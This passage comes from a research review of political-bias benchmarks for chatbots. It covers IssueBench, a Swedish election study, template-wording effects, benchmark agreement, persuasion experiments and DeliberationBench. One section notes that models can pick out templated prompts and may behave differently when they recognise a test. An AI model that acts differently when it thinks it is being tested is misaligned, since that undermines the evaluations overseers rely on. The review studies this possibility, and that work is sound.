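Researchers can avoid artificial conditions by starting from what people have really typed. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) collected 1.77 million opening messages from five datasets of chatbot conversations for *IssueBench*. They filtered these to about 32,100 messages on political matters and grouped similar ones to find 212 issues. Annotators then took the messages that asked for help with writing and replaced the topic with a blank, leaving spelling mistakes in place. This produced 3,916 templates, such as a request to write a blog post about a topic.

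Each issue has three framings, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining 212 issues, three framings and 3,916 templates gives 2,490,576 prompts. A model sorts each reply into one of five categories from "only pro" to "only con", or marks it as a refusal. The researchers first tested this classifier on 500 replies they had labelled by hand. It often confused "only" with "mostly" but almost never mistook support for opposition.

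The neutral framing shows which way a model leans when nobody asks it to take a side. In November 2024, GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly positive or mostly negative text on 111 of the 212 issues. Some of this leaning is desirable, because the issues include domestic violence and white supremacy. Röttger and colleagues could match 20 issues with answers from American voters on a political website. On 17 of them, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. On the death penalty, the models were also further from the middle than either party's voters. The eight models behaved almost identically except on a few issues, such as Chinese politics.

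In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. They combined 77 translated templates and three framings with 107 policy proposals, most of which came from online tools that match voters with parties. Six models received 24,717 prompts each, or 148,302 in total.

By then the models no longer behaved alike. In the neutral framing, GPT gave mostly neutral or balanced replies on 77 of the 107 issues, Gemini on 43 and Grok on only 9. On 50 issues, most of Grok's replies gave only arguments in favour.

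Some of the proposals are left-wing and others right-wing, so how often a model argues in favour does not show which way it leans. The researchers therefore calculated each model's average position on each proposal, from −2 (against) to +2 (in favour). On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 while the other five models averaged +0.83. On repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, Grok scored +1.92 and the others averaged +0.79. Grok was less favourable than the others to the liberal proposal and more favourable to the conservative one, so a habit of agreeing with everything cannot explain both results. Grok was also more supportive than the others of deportation for minor offences and of prison sentences for children.

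Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) summarised the study for the press. Its headline is based on a comparison with parties, which is less informative than the results on particular issues. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, with Grok almost equally close to the centre-right Moderates, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The distance measure also favours parties with mild positions. Each party's position on an issue is scored −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that wrote only balanced text, scoring 0 on every issue, would appear closest to the party with the most scores of −1 or +1.

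The scores also depend on a single classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Bruinsma and colleagues had prepared 540 replies for two people to code by hand, but that check was unfinished when they published.

### Which disagreements are real?

| Test | What counts as unbiased | Result for GPT | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An answer with none of five forms of bias | GPT-5 about 30% less biased than older models | Not tested |
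| Anthropic, November 2025 | Equally good help with opposing requests | GPT-5: 89% | Grok 4: 96% |
| Washington Post, June 2026 | Both sides in a 30-word answer | GPT-5.5: 17% both sides, 80% left only | 27% both sides, 40% left only, 33% right only |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, September 2026 | Neutral or balanced text about a Swedish proposal | Neutral on 77 of 107 issues | Grok 4.3: neutral on 9 of 107 issues |

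The two companies' results for GPT-5 do not conflict. OpenAI compared it with its predecessors and Anthropic with its competitors, and a model can do better than the first group but worse than the second.

The Post and the Swedish study seem to contradict each other about GPT. Different model versions probably explain little of this, because the Swedish study used the version labelled as the latest ChatGPT model in May 2026, about a month before the Post published. The tasks differed far more, since the Post allowed 30 words on American disputes and the Swedish prompts allowed several hundred on proposals such as a meat tax. The LessWrong rerun shows that changing only the length and instructions can shift GPT-5.5's answers from mostly one-sided to mostly two-sided.

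Both results are compatible with a mild left-wing lean. The Swedish scoring counts a reply as neutral unless it overwhelmingly favours one side, so a text that covers both sides and mildly prefers one would usually count as neutral. If the reply were limited to 30 words, the same preference could produce a one-sided answer.

Grok looks even more inconsistent. It was among the most even-handed models in Anthropic's test, slightly left-leaning in the Post's and conservative on several issues in the Swedish one. But Anthropic tested an older version, Grok 4, and measured its willingness to help both sides, which is weak evidence of what Grok writes when nobody specifies a side.

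The other two results agree better than they seem to, because both put Grok to the right of its competitors. In the Post's test, a third of Grok's answers contained only right-leaning arguments, and no other model exceeded 7%. Khetan and Khetan also found Grok furthest right in role-play. It was the only one of eight models with an average on the right, although that average was not significantly different from zero. Rankings of models often change from test to test, but Grok's position at the right-hand end has been fairly stable, even though the tests put the centre in different places.

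Some disagreements are about what a good answer is, so they would remain even if everyone collected more data and tested the same model version with the same prompts. If a user asks for an essay in favour of a wealth tax and the model adds a paragraph on the tax's drawbacks, Anthropic counts that as acknowledging opposing perspectives, while Röttger and colleagues call it a subtle distortion of what the user wanted. The Post and its LessWrong critic also disagree about which questions have two sides that a fair answer must include.

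### When a template takes a side

The phrase that fills the blank in a set of templates has to fit every sentence, and it may itself express an opinion. In the Swedish study, one "neutral" prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, so a model that writes in favour may simply be following the instruction.

This may explain why no model wrote mostly critical text on any of the 107 issues in the neutral framing, even though the list includes leaving NATO and leaving the European Union. The models were able to criticise, since each complied in at least 97% of replies on average when the prompt called the proposal a bad idea. Bruinsma and colleagues warn that the wording of the proposals may have contributed. GPT might therefore have given many neutral replies partly because it resists leading prompts better than Grok does.

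*Templated or fully synthetic?* tested the effect of wording directly in August 2026. For six topics, it compared 2,700 prompts built from templates with 2,700 that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after seeing examples of real prompts. Both sets covered requests for writing, information and opinions, from users who were neutral or favoured one side. Three models from different countries scored the replies by majority vote, from −2 for one side to +2 for the other.

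When supposedly neutral users asked for information about climate change, GPT 5.4 mini leaned further towards urgent action with templates (−1.63) than with synthetic prompts (−0.39). The templates referred to "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which already implies that a response is needed. Across all 18 combinations of topic and request with a neutral user, replies to templates were on average 0.48 points from the middle, compared with 0.07 for synthetic prompts. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of the difference.

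The lower scores are not necessarily correct, because Claude may write more carefully neutral questions than real people do, and neutral questions tend to get balanced replies. Testing with real prompts could settle this, but the chat logs contained too few of them for most combinations of topic, request and viewpoint. The experiment does show that two researchers could test the same model on the same topic and report quite different slants because they built their prompts differently. The effect was similar in Grok 4.3, the only other model tested.

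Realism might also matter because a model could behave differently when it recognises a test. Three people and three models ranked prompts by how likely a real user was to have typed them. People put the templated prompt first 24.7% of the time, compared with 39.2% for real prompts and 36.1% for synthetic ones. The models put the templated prompt first 15.5% of the time, and their rankings were much more alike than the people's.

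So models can pick out templated prompts when asked to compare them. The study did not test whether models notice such prompts while answering them, or whether noticing changes their answers. Models may behave differently when they are being tested, which could cause errors in all these benchmarks, and nobody involved in them has measured how large those errors are.

### Agreement among 56 benchmarks

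If prompts, formats and graders all affect the score, two tests may agree because they share a method rather than because they measure the same construct. Desai and colleagues compared 56 benchmarks to look for this pattern and found only weak agreement among many safety tests of the same concept.

They began with tests of racial and gender bias. If these tests measured gender bias well, a model's gender scores on two benchmarks should be similar. Instead, gender scores were closer to racial scores from the same benchmark than to gender scores from another. The design of the test predicted the ranking of models better than the kind of bias it was supposed to measure did.

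The researchers then examined benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal to estimate how strongly a shared concept and a shared format each predicted the correlation between two benchmarks. When they divided the formats into multiple choice, free answers matched against a key, and free answers graded by a model, both factors predicted the correlation, but the coefficient for format was twice as large (0.275 versus 0.138). When they distinguished only between tests graded by a model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted any additional agreement.

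Political tests might do better, but those from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Swedish researchers all use a model as grader, so agreement among them could come partly from that shared method. Separating the two explanations would require running the same versions of many models through several political tests, with several graders for each. With 53 models, as in the study by Desai and colleagues, a correlation of 0.86 would have a 95% interval of about 0.77 to 0.92, compared with 0.16 to 0.98 with six models.

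## Does a slant in a model's answers predict its effect on people?

Bias benchmark scores would describe only text even if every benchmark ranked the models in the same order. Much of the worry about slant is that voters might drift towards whichever side their chatbot favours. Anyone who measures bias for that reason needs the score to predict that drift, a property called criterion validity.

### Slant, capacity and default influence

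Reports about political persuasion by AI often run together three quantities.

- **Slant** is a property of the text, such as whether an explanation of a wealth tax favours one side.
- **Capacity to persuade** is how far a model moves people's views when somebody instructs it to argue for a position.
- **Default influence** is how far a model moves people's views when nobody has told it to persuade them.

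The unbiased chatbot in the car-ban example had a large default influence. If a campaign group instructed the same chatbot to persuade residents to support the ban, the change in their views would reflect its capacity. That capacity could be very large even in a model whose ordinary answers are carefully balanced.

### One model with three slants

The most direct way to test whether slant influences people is to vary only the slant. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a separate study from Fisher's paper on neutrality, did this with 299 American Democrats and Republicans. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Hidden text before each of the participant's messages told the model to respond as "a radical left US Democrat", "a radical right US Republican" or "a neutral US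 citizen", without revealing its politics. On the Political Compass Test, the neutral version declined to take a stance on 76% of the propositions, compared with 6% for the conservative version and none for the liberal one.

In the first task, participants learned about obscure topics by chatting with the model. On topics that liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, an American law against illegal wildlife trade, the conservative version moved members of both parties to the right compared with the neutral version. The regression coefficients were about 1.4, so the odds of a more conservative shift were roughly four times as high (e^1.4 ≈ 4).

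In the second task, participants divided a city's spare funds among four services, got the model's advice and then revised their budgets. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who consulted the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 points more.

This is good evidence that a strong slant can cause influence, but much weaker evidence about the effects of the small differences that benchmarks find between commercial models. The hidden text gave the model a position on each topic, and in the budget task it named the services the model should favor funding. Nearly half the participants in that task asked the model for its opinion, which invited slanted answers. The study also tested only three settings of one old model, so it cannot show whether a model that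 scores 0.10 on OpenAI's bias scale influences people more than one that scores 0.05.

The neutral version looked centrist on a questionnaire, but its score did not predict how opinions changed after people talked to it. On the liberal-supported topics, both Democrats and Republicans moved left, and they moved no further with the liberal version. Participants may have liked these policies once they knew what they were. The second questionnaire also dropped the option "I don't know enough to say", so people who had started with no opinion had to pick a side. The cause is uncertain because Fisher and colleagues had no group that skipped the conversation.

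About 54% of the participants given a slanted version recognised the bias, and they were influenced about as much as those who didn't. That seems to conflict with *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, in which even a light warning about bias reduced persuasion by 23%. The warning experiment is stronger evidence because it assigned the warnings at random, whereas people who notice bias unprompted may differ from others in many ways. If warnings work, the same slanted text will affect users who trust the model differently from users who don't, and a score based only on the text cannot measure that difference.

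### Models that already lean

Few users talk to a chatbot instructed to act as a political radical. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) studies the slants that models already have. The first version, from May 2025, reported that voters became up to 5 percentage points more likely to share a chatbot's preference after discussing an issue with it. A revised version, with a new sample, separates models instructed to argue from models left to their default behavior, and supports a different conclusion.

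The researchers first asked 43 models to support or oppose policies from a large survey of American voters. They scored each topic separately, because a model that looks moderate overall may combine liberal answers on healthcare with conservative ones on policing. For gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, they then picked models from the conservative and liberal ends of the range.

In the experiment, 1,523 Americans each considered one proposal on each of the four topics. Before giving their view, they usually talked with a model for three minutes. Some models had a hidden instruction to argue for one side, while others had instructions only to stay on topic and behave naturally. For comparison, some participants talked with a model instructed to present both sides, and others had no conversation.

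Models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect. The estimate was −0.2 percentage points, and the odds ratio was 0.98 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.17), where 1 means no movement towards the model's measured position. Telling a model to argue a side raised its effect by 10.6 points. The paper also reports an average effect of 3.5 points, but this depends on the researchers' chosen mix of the two kinds of conversation, so it doesn't describe any chatbot that people use.

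The experiment could still have missed a small effect. Before collecting the data, Aldahoul and colleagues decided that the smallest effect worth detecting was an odds ratio of 1.25 in each direction. Comparing a conservative model with a liberal one combines both directions, giving 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56. The upper end of the interval, 1.17, is well below that. To put it in percentage points, note that the pooled odds ratio of 1.48 corresponds to 3.5 points:

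3.5 / ln(1.48) ≈ 8.9 points per unit of log odds

8.9 × ln(1.17) ≈ 1.4 points

So the result is compatible with a default effect of about one point, which could matter in a close election.

This study comes closer than the others to testing whether a slant score predicts influence, and it found no sign that the score does. This may be because mildly slanted conversation does not persuade people, or because the questionnaire did not predict how slanted the conversations would be.

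The second explanation is plausible. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers gave five other models political questions from real ChatGPT conversations. A panel of three AI judges rated 64% to 80% of each model's replies as neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had served as one of the conservative-leaning models on gun control, but across all topics the panel rated 17.6% of its replies as liberal and only 2.8% as conservative. A model can evidently give conservative one-word answers on a survey and write little that is conservative in conversation. If that happened in the experiment, participants saw little of the slant that was supposed to influence them.

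### Persuading on instruction

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) measured models' capacity to persuade in two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. The issues were a $15 federal minimum wage and lower, in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, conversations with models arguing for the tuition policy raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Models arguing against the minimum wage increase moved opinion by 13.6 points. An advert in an earlier study had moved it by about 5.9 points, after adjusting for differences between the two samples.

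The second experiment had 6,157 participants, and each model argued against the participant's existing view. Half the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and the rest used an instruction to rely on information. The table shows how many percentage points each model moved opinion.

| Model | Both instructions | Plain | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
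| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues describe the ranking as stable across issues, with Claude most persuasive and Grok least. It is less stable across instructions, since GPT-5 came first with the plain instruction and last with the other. The averages are also uncertain, with standard errors of 2.9 to 5.1 points, partly because the effects varied widely between issues and between the two sides. The gap between Claude and Grok is clearer on the minimum wage alone, where Claude's effect was 16.7 points and Grok's was 10.7. Each figure has a standard error of 1.4, so the 6.0-point gap is about three times its own standard error of 2.0 (√(1.4² + 1.4²)).

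These experiments did not measure slant. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the liberal side. Claude moved opinion by 26.2 points when arguing for that side and 11.8 when arguing for the other. Grok, which has come out furthest right in several bias tests, had almost the same imbalance in proportion, at 16.9 and 7.9 points, so a left-wing slant is an unlikely explanation. The models always argued against the participant's own view, so only people who opposed these policies heard the liberal case, and they may have been easier to persuade.

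Anthropic has published even-handedness scores for three of the four models in the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. GPT-5 has the lowest of the three scores but only the second-highest capacity. Three models are far too few to establish a relationship between even-handedness and capacity.

### From capacity to ordinary use

A model's capacity to persuade is also a poor guide to its effect on people who use it for their own purposes. The eight-week experiment on basic income used DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues had each model argue openly with people about basic income. A single conversation moved views by 0.56 standard deviations for DeepSeek and 0.82 for Claude, while eight weeks of covert argument by the same models moved them by 0.034.

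The researchers also expressed the main results as votes on a hypothetical payment of $1,500 a month. The covert campaign would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (interval −1.6 to 3.7), while one open conversation would have changed it by 21 points (interval 16.9 to 24.9).

Part of the difference is exposure. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations with the people it was trying to influence. The hidden instruction increased the share of people who heard the assigned argument at least once by 51 percentage points. The average effect on those additional people is therefore roughly:

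0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is only about a fifth of the 0.36 from an open conversation, so exposure can't be the whole explanation. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation where it came up, compared with 212 in the open ones. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard 2.4 times as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views did not shift any more.

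Users rated the chatbot 0.12 standard deviations more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it. In this case, the slant had a larger measured effect on users' opinions of the chatbot than on their politics.

A bias benchmark uses only political prompts, so it doesn't measure how many people get political answers from a model, or how often. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of American conversations with Claude during one week in September 2026. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. These small percentages can still involve many people because the total number of conversations is very large.

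In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. This result also concerns a model's capacity to persuade, so it doesn't show that small effects from default behavior would last as long or accumulate.

### What would link slant to influence

The next table shows which quantities each experiment covers. It includes the study by Hewitt and colleagues, in which six models acting as discussion partners shifted people's views similarly.

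| Experiment | Slant | Capacity | Default influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | Three versions of one model | In part, because the model had instructions to take a side | Only roughly, through the neutral version |
| Aldahoul and colleagues | 43 models, by questionnaire | Yes | Yes, for models at each end of the scale |
| Chen and colleagues | No | Yes, for seven models | No |
| Velez and colleagues | One hidden instruction | Yes, open and covert | No |
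| Hewitt and colleagues | No | No | Yes, for six models |

None of these studies can test criterion validity, because that requires a slant score and a measure of default influence for each of many models, on the same issues and with the same prompts. The best design would score the conversations that participants had. If the score then failed to predict influence, a mismatch between a questionnaire and a chat could not explain the failure.

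The comparison would also have to be between models on the same issue. Suppose all models lean towards stricter climate policy, and most people favour it more after learning about it from any source. Pooling climate with other issues would then produce a correlation between slant and influence even if the slant had no effect.

Such a study would be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r at the usual significance level, the number of models n should be about:

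n = 3 + [(1.96 + 0.84) / z]²

Here z is the same conversion of r as in the confidence interval for Anthropic's graders. For a correlation of 0.5, z is 0.549 and n is 29. Chen and colleagues' second experiment used about 1,540 people per model, so at that rate 29 models would need roughly 45,000 people. Even 45,000 may be too few, because default effects are probably much smaller than the effects of deliberate persuasion, and random error in estimating them would weaken the correlation.

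Another obstacle is that commercial models often lean the same way, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. If 29 models have nearly the same slant, slant can explain little of the difference in their effects. Researchers could avoid this problem by extending the design of Fisher and colleagues, giving one model a series of slants from very mild to extreme. That would show how strong a slant must be to influence people, but not whether a slant from an instruction works like one from training.

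Existing transcripts offer an easier start. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to rate 4,790 persuasive conversations for ten strategies, on scales from 1 to 5. Each extra point for hedging and acknowledging trade-offs was associated with 0.12 points less movement on a five-point opinion scale. Anthropic's grader scores a similar feature, whether a reply mentions opposing perspectives, so some features in bias rubrics may be related to influence. But a model may also hedge more when the user resists, and that resistance would then explain both the hedging and the small change in opinion.

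### Reading a bias score as a measure of risk

If a school is choosing between two chatbots that score 0.05 and 0.10 on OpenAI's scale, these experiments give it no reason to think that the second would change pupils' opinions more, let alone twice as much. The school could still reasonably prefer the first, since it is unfair to give a pupil worse help because of the politics of a request, even if nobody's opinion changes.

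An extreme score deserves more concern than a small difference between two low ones. The radical versions of GPT-3.5 and the models instructed to argue a side substantially shifted people's views, so a chatbot that consistently argues for one side in its ordinary answers probably would too. Evidence is lacking on the effects of the much milder slants that most commercial models show.

A good score is little assurance that a model won't be used for deliberate persuasion. Anthropic's test rewards models that argue equally well for opposing sides on request, and a campaign could use that skill. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, there was only one conversation in which a model refused to persuade the participant. The risk therefore depends heavily on who writes a chatbot's instructions, and those instructions may change after the chatbot is tested.

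Slant tests could help detect such a change. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors check whether a chatbot starts to give different, more politicised answers to the same prompts. If an auditor finds that answers about immigration have shifted sharply since last month, they have reason to ask what the company changed, even without knowing how many users the new answers will persuade.

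## How does DeliberationBench measure influence, and what did it find?

Persuasion experiments measure how much a conversation changes people's views, but not whether the change is good. DeliberationBench adds a standard for judging that, based on deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens studies and discusses policy. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 questions that groups of Americans had answered before and after such a poll, and put them to new participants before and after a conversation with a language model. If opinions shift after the conversations much as they did in the polls, Hewitt and colleagues treat this as initial evidence that the models' influence is acceptable.

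### Four polls and 65 questions

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling at Stanford in the 1980s. *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* (Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt) reports that organisers have since held more than 150 such polls in 50 countries. They first survey participants on a list of proposals. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups with people who may disagree, and question a panel of experts. They then retake the survey.

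The oldest of the four polls in the benchmark brought 523 registered voters to Dallas. It ran from 19 to 22 September 2019, according to Stanford University's *America in One Room*. Salon's *Civil discourse over "civil war"* (2019) describes large sessions with experts on subjects such as tax policy, and discussion groups of 14 or 15 people. A control group of 844 people answered the same questionnaires before and after the event, according to its executive summary, also titled *America in One Room*.

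| Deliberative poll | US participants | Topics, with the number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2019 | 523 | Taxes (5), benefits (4) |
| America in One Room: Climate and Energy, 2021 | 962 | Fossil fuel targets (4), alternative energy (8) |
| America in One Room: Democratic Reform, 2022 | 582 | Ranked-choice voting (3), rules that make voting easier or harder (5) |
| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | 393 | Six topics about AI chatbots (36) |

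The polls had 2,460 participants in total. The first three provide 29 questions on US policy, and the fourth provides 36 on how AI chatbots should behave, such as whether they should be as human-like as possible and whether they may give offensive answers.

Hewitt and colleagues list all 65 questions in their supplement, but the topic counts in the paper's table add up to 63. The table probably leaves out two chatbot questions that ask people to place themselves between two opposing views, whereas nearly all the others ask how strongly people support or oppose a statement. Without these two questions, the supplement's counts match the table's for every topic.

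The researchers preferred recent polls on subjects that had changed little since the polling, so they left out immigration and some other issues. The US half of the benchmark therefore covers taxes, benefits, energy and voting, and doesn't measure how models influence people on some of the most heated disputes.

### One question in both settings

One tax question is about an annual wealth tax on the richest taxpayers, rated from 0 (strong opposition) to 10 (strong support). The 523 voters rated the proposal before the weekend in Dallas and again at its end. Suppose their average rating rose from 6.0 to 6.4 (invented numbers). The poll's shift on this question would be the average after minus the average before, or +0.4.

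In the experiment, a participant whose topic is tax reform rates the wealth tax and the other four tax proposals. A chat window then opens, with a suggestion to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner. The text box already contains an editable opening message, which tells the model that the user is taking part in a survey and wants to explore their own views on the topic. After sending two to ten messages, the participant rates the proposals again. If the average rating among everyone who discussed taxes rises from 5.8 to 5.9, the models' shift is +0.1.

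The wealth tax question is one point on a chart, at +0.4 on the poll axis and +0.1 on the model axis. The other questions are plotted the same way, and the main analysis tests whether the two sets of shifts are correlated.

Because r doesn't depend on the overall size of the shifts, it can be high even if a short chat changes opinions less than a weekend of discussion does. But r also doesn't depend on the average shift, so it could be strongly positive even if every proposal gained support in the polls and lost support after conversations with models. The mix of proposals makes this unlikely here. The tax questions, for example, include both a new wealth tax and the repeal of the estate tax, so a general drift to the left would raise support for one and lower it for the other. Still, a positive correlation across questions does not guarantee agreement on any particular one.

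### The experiment

Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. They randomly assigned each person one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Each person had a 75% chance of discussing the assigned topic and a 25% chance of chatting about travel instead. On average, this gives about 256 people per topic who discussed it and 85 who did not.

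DeliberationBench aimed to measure the models' default influence, so the system prompt for the policy conversations contained only an instruction not to reveal the model's name or company. Hiding these details kept participants' opinions of particular AI companies from affecting the results. The conversations averaged 10 minutes and 6.6 participant messages, and 72% of participants rated theirs enjoyable.

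The opening message may have affected the models' behaviour more than the system prompt did. A user who announces a survey and asks for a discussion partner invites a careful, exploratory reply, while someone who types "is a wealth tax a good idea?" might get a more direct opinion. The experiment therefore comes close to measuring default influence, but only for one fairly reflective way of using a chatbot.

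### What the travel conversations rule out

Half of the 12 topics concern chatbots, so using one could itself change people's answers. A pleasant chat about Portugal, for example, might make someone more relaxed about human-like AI. Answering the same questions twice in quick succession may also change the answers. The travel group had both experiences, and its system prompt told the model to discuss only travel. Without that instruction, participants might have brought up the policy questions they had just answered.

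Hewitt and colleagues also conclude that their result does not come from people thinking about the issue independently. The travel group is weak evidence for this. Its members had answered questions about taxes, but nobody asked them to spend ten minutes thinking about the subject. People who did so alone, or who read a leaflet on taxes, might have shifted in the same way as those who talked to GPT-5. The experiment by Fisher and colleagues left a similar question open, because the liberal and neutral versions of GPT-3.5 both moved people left on the same topics. Separating the model's effect from the effect of reflection would require a third group that reads or writes about the topic without AI.

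### Do opinions shift as they did in the polls?

The researchers preregistered the experimental conditions and main research questions, meaning they recorded them publicly in advance. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the one with a striking result. The plan included the comparison of average shifts with the polls.

That comparison showed a positive association for both sets of questions (p = 0.02 for US policy and p = 0.01 for AI chatbots). The travel group showed no significant association for either set (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26).

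A p-value does not say how strong an association is. Hewitt and colleagues show the correlations in figures and give only the p-values in their text, but a rough estimate is possible. In the standard test of a correlation across n questions, r is related to a test statistic t:

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

For the 29 US policy questions, p = 0.02 corresponds to a t of about 2.47 and an r of about 0.43. For the 36 chatbot questions, p = 0.01 corresponds to a t of about 2.73 and an r of about 0.42. These correlations are estimates from the p-values, not the paper's own coefficients. Squaring them gives about 0.18, so differences between the polls' shifts would account for roughly 18% of the variation in the models' shifts. This is a moderate relationship, so the models and the polls could still disagree on many individual questions.

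The estimate assumes that every question provides independent evidence, which is doubtful. The three questions on ranked-choice voting differ only in whether they concern local, state or congressional elections. The same people answered all three, and anyone persuaded by a conversation on one probably changed their answers to the others. Either the test treated the questions as independent, in which case its p-values are too small, or it allowed for the grouping into topics, in which case the correlations must be larger than 0.4 to give the same p-values. In the extreme case where each of the six US topics counted as a single observation, p = 0.02 would require an r of about 0.88.

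Random error, by contrast, weakens the measured correlation, because both the polls and the experiment estimate each shift from a limited sample. Hewitt and colleagues therefore expect the true relationship to be stronger than the measured one. They also found significant correlations within groups defined by party and by initial attitude.

The comparison with the travel group is weaker evidence than it appears from the p-values. The travel group has a third as many people, so the standard errors of its average shifts are about 1.7 times as large, and a real association would be harder to detect. Finding a significant association in one group but not the other also doesn't establish that the two associations differ. A direct test would compare them, or subtract the travel group's shift from the discussion group's on each question before calculating the correlation. The paper instead reports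 the two groups separately. Its results are still consistent with discussion of the topic being responsible, and they make simply using a chatbot a less likely explanation.

### How much did people change their minds?

About 44% of participants who discussed a policy topic said the conversation had changed their views, and the share was almost the same for US policy and AI chatbots. Ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points per person on US policy and 1.30 points on AI chatbots.

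These two averages ignore direction. If one person moves from 5 to 6 and another from 5 to 4, the average change is zero but the average absolute change is 1. Averaging absolute changes can detect influence that pushes people in different directions, but it also counts every random change in an answer. People rarely have an exact number in mind, and somebody who gives the wealth tax a 6 may give it a 7 fifteen minutes later for no particular reason.

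Random variation could in principle produce the whole 0.94. Suppose that each answer varies around a person's settled view along a bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ. With no influence at all, the average absolute difference between two answers is:

average absolute change = 2σ / √π

Setting this equal to 0.94 gives a σ of 0.83, which is less than one step on the scale. The larger figure for AI chatbots might likewise reflect less settled opinions rather than stronger influence. The nearly equal shares of people who reported changing their minds are weak evidence for this.

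The travel group is therefore essential, because its answers also vary randomly. Hewitt and colleagues report that the models shifted views significantly compared with that group, so random variation does not explain all of the change. But 0.94 and 1.30 are raw changes among people who discussed the topics, so they do not isolate the effect of the conversations. The effects were also modest compared with those in earlier studies in which models were told to persuade.

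Subtracting the travel group's average absolute change would not give the exact effect either. Suppose random variation alone gives individual changes a standard deviation of 1.0, and the conversation adds shifts in both directions with a standard deviation of 0.5. The combined standard deviation is √(1.0² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. If both sets of changes are normally distributed, the average absolute change rises from 0.80 to 0.89, so subtraction gives an effect of 0.09, although the conversation's own shifts average 0.40 in size.

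The main comparison with the polls avoids most of this problem, because it keeps the direction of each change. When about 256 people rate the wealth tax twice, random rises and falls largely cancel out, and the average shift has a standard error of perhaps 0.07 points.

### The spread of opinion

Two groups can have the same average shift even if the members of one move towards agreement and the members of the other move further apart. Hewitt and colleagues looked at this in two ways.

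In a preregistered exploratory analysis, Kroner Dale and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the ratings for each question before and after the conversations. It rose by 0.11 points for US policy and 0.10 for AI chatbots, but fell by 0.13 in the polls. They give only this one figure for the polls and mention only the US policy polls as an example of the fall.

The other analysis, which was not preregistered, measured partisan polarisation as the distance between the average Democratic and Republican ratings. That distance shrank by 0.31 points in the polls (p = 0.02) but did not change significantly after the AI conversations (+0.03 points, p = 0.71).

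| Change in | After AI conversations | In the polls | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread, US policy | +0.11 | −0.13 | Preregistered as exploratory |
| Spread, AI chatbots | +0.10 | No separate figure | Preregistered as exploratory |
| Partisan gap | +0.03 | −0.31 | Not preregistered |

The spread of ratings can grow while the partisan gap stays the same. For example, two Democrats might rate a proposal 6 and 8, and two Republicans might rate it 2 and 4. If the Democrats later choose 5 and 9 and the Republicans 1 and 5, the party averages are still 7 and 3, but opinions within each party have moved apart.

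The evidence that AI conversations increased the spread is not strong. The rise was clearly significant compared with the ratings before the conversation (p < 0.01), but not compared with the change in the travel group (p = 0.07). The second comparison matters more because people may give more extreme ratings the second time they see a question, whatever they talked about in between. However, the small travel group makes this comparison imprecise, and a p-value of 0.07 does not prove that the conversations had no effect. Hewitt and colleagues describe an "unexpected increase" in their discussion, but Kroner Dale and colleagues' more cautious statement that the conversations did not reduce the spread fits the data better.

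The contrast with the polls is clearer for the partisan gap. The estimated change of +0.03 (p = 0.71) implies a standard error of about 0.08 and a 95% interval of roughly −0.13 to +0.19. This interval includes a small fall in the gap but excludes one as large as the 0.31 fall in the polls. The researchers chose this analysis after making their plan, so it would be worth repeating on new data.

The polls' result fits earlier findings. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) examined the 2019 event. Stanford News (2021) reports that Democrats and Republicans began far apart on 26 of about 49 proposals and moved closer on 22 of those, significantly on 19. DeliberationBench uses only nine questions from that event, so its figure of 0.31 does not simply repeat the earlier result.

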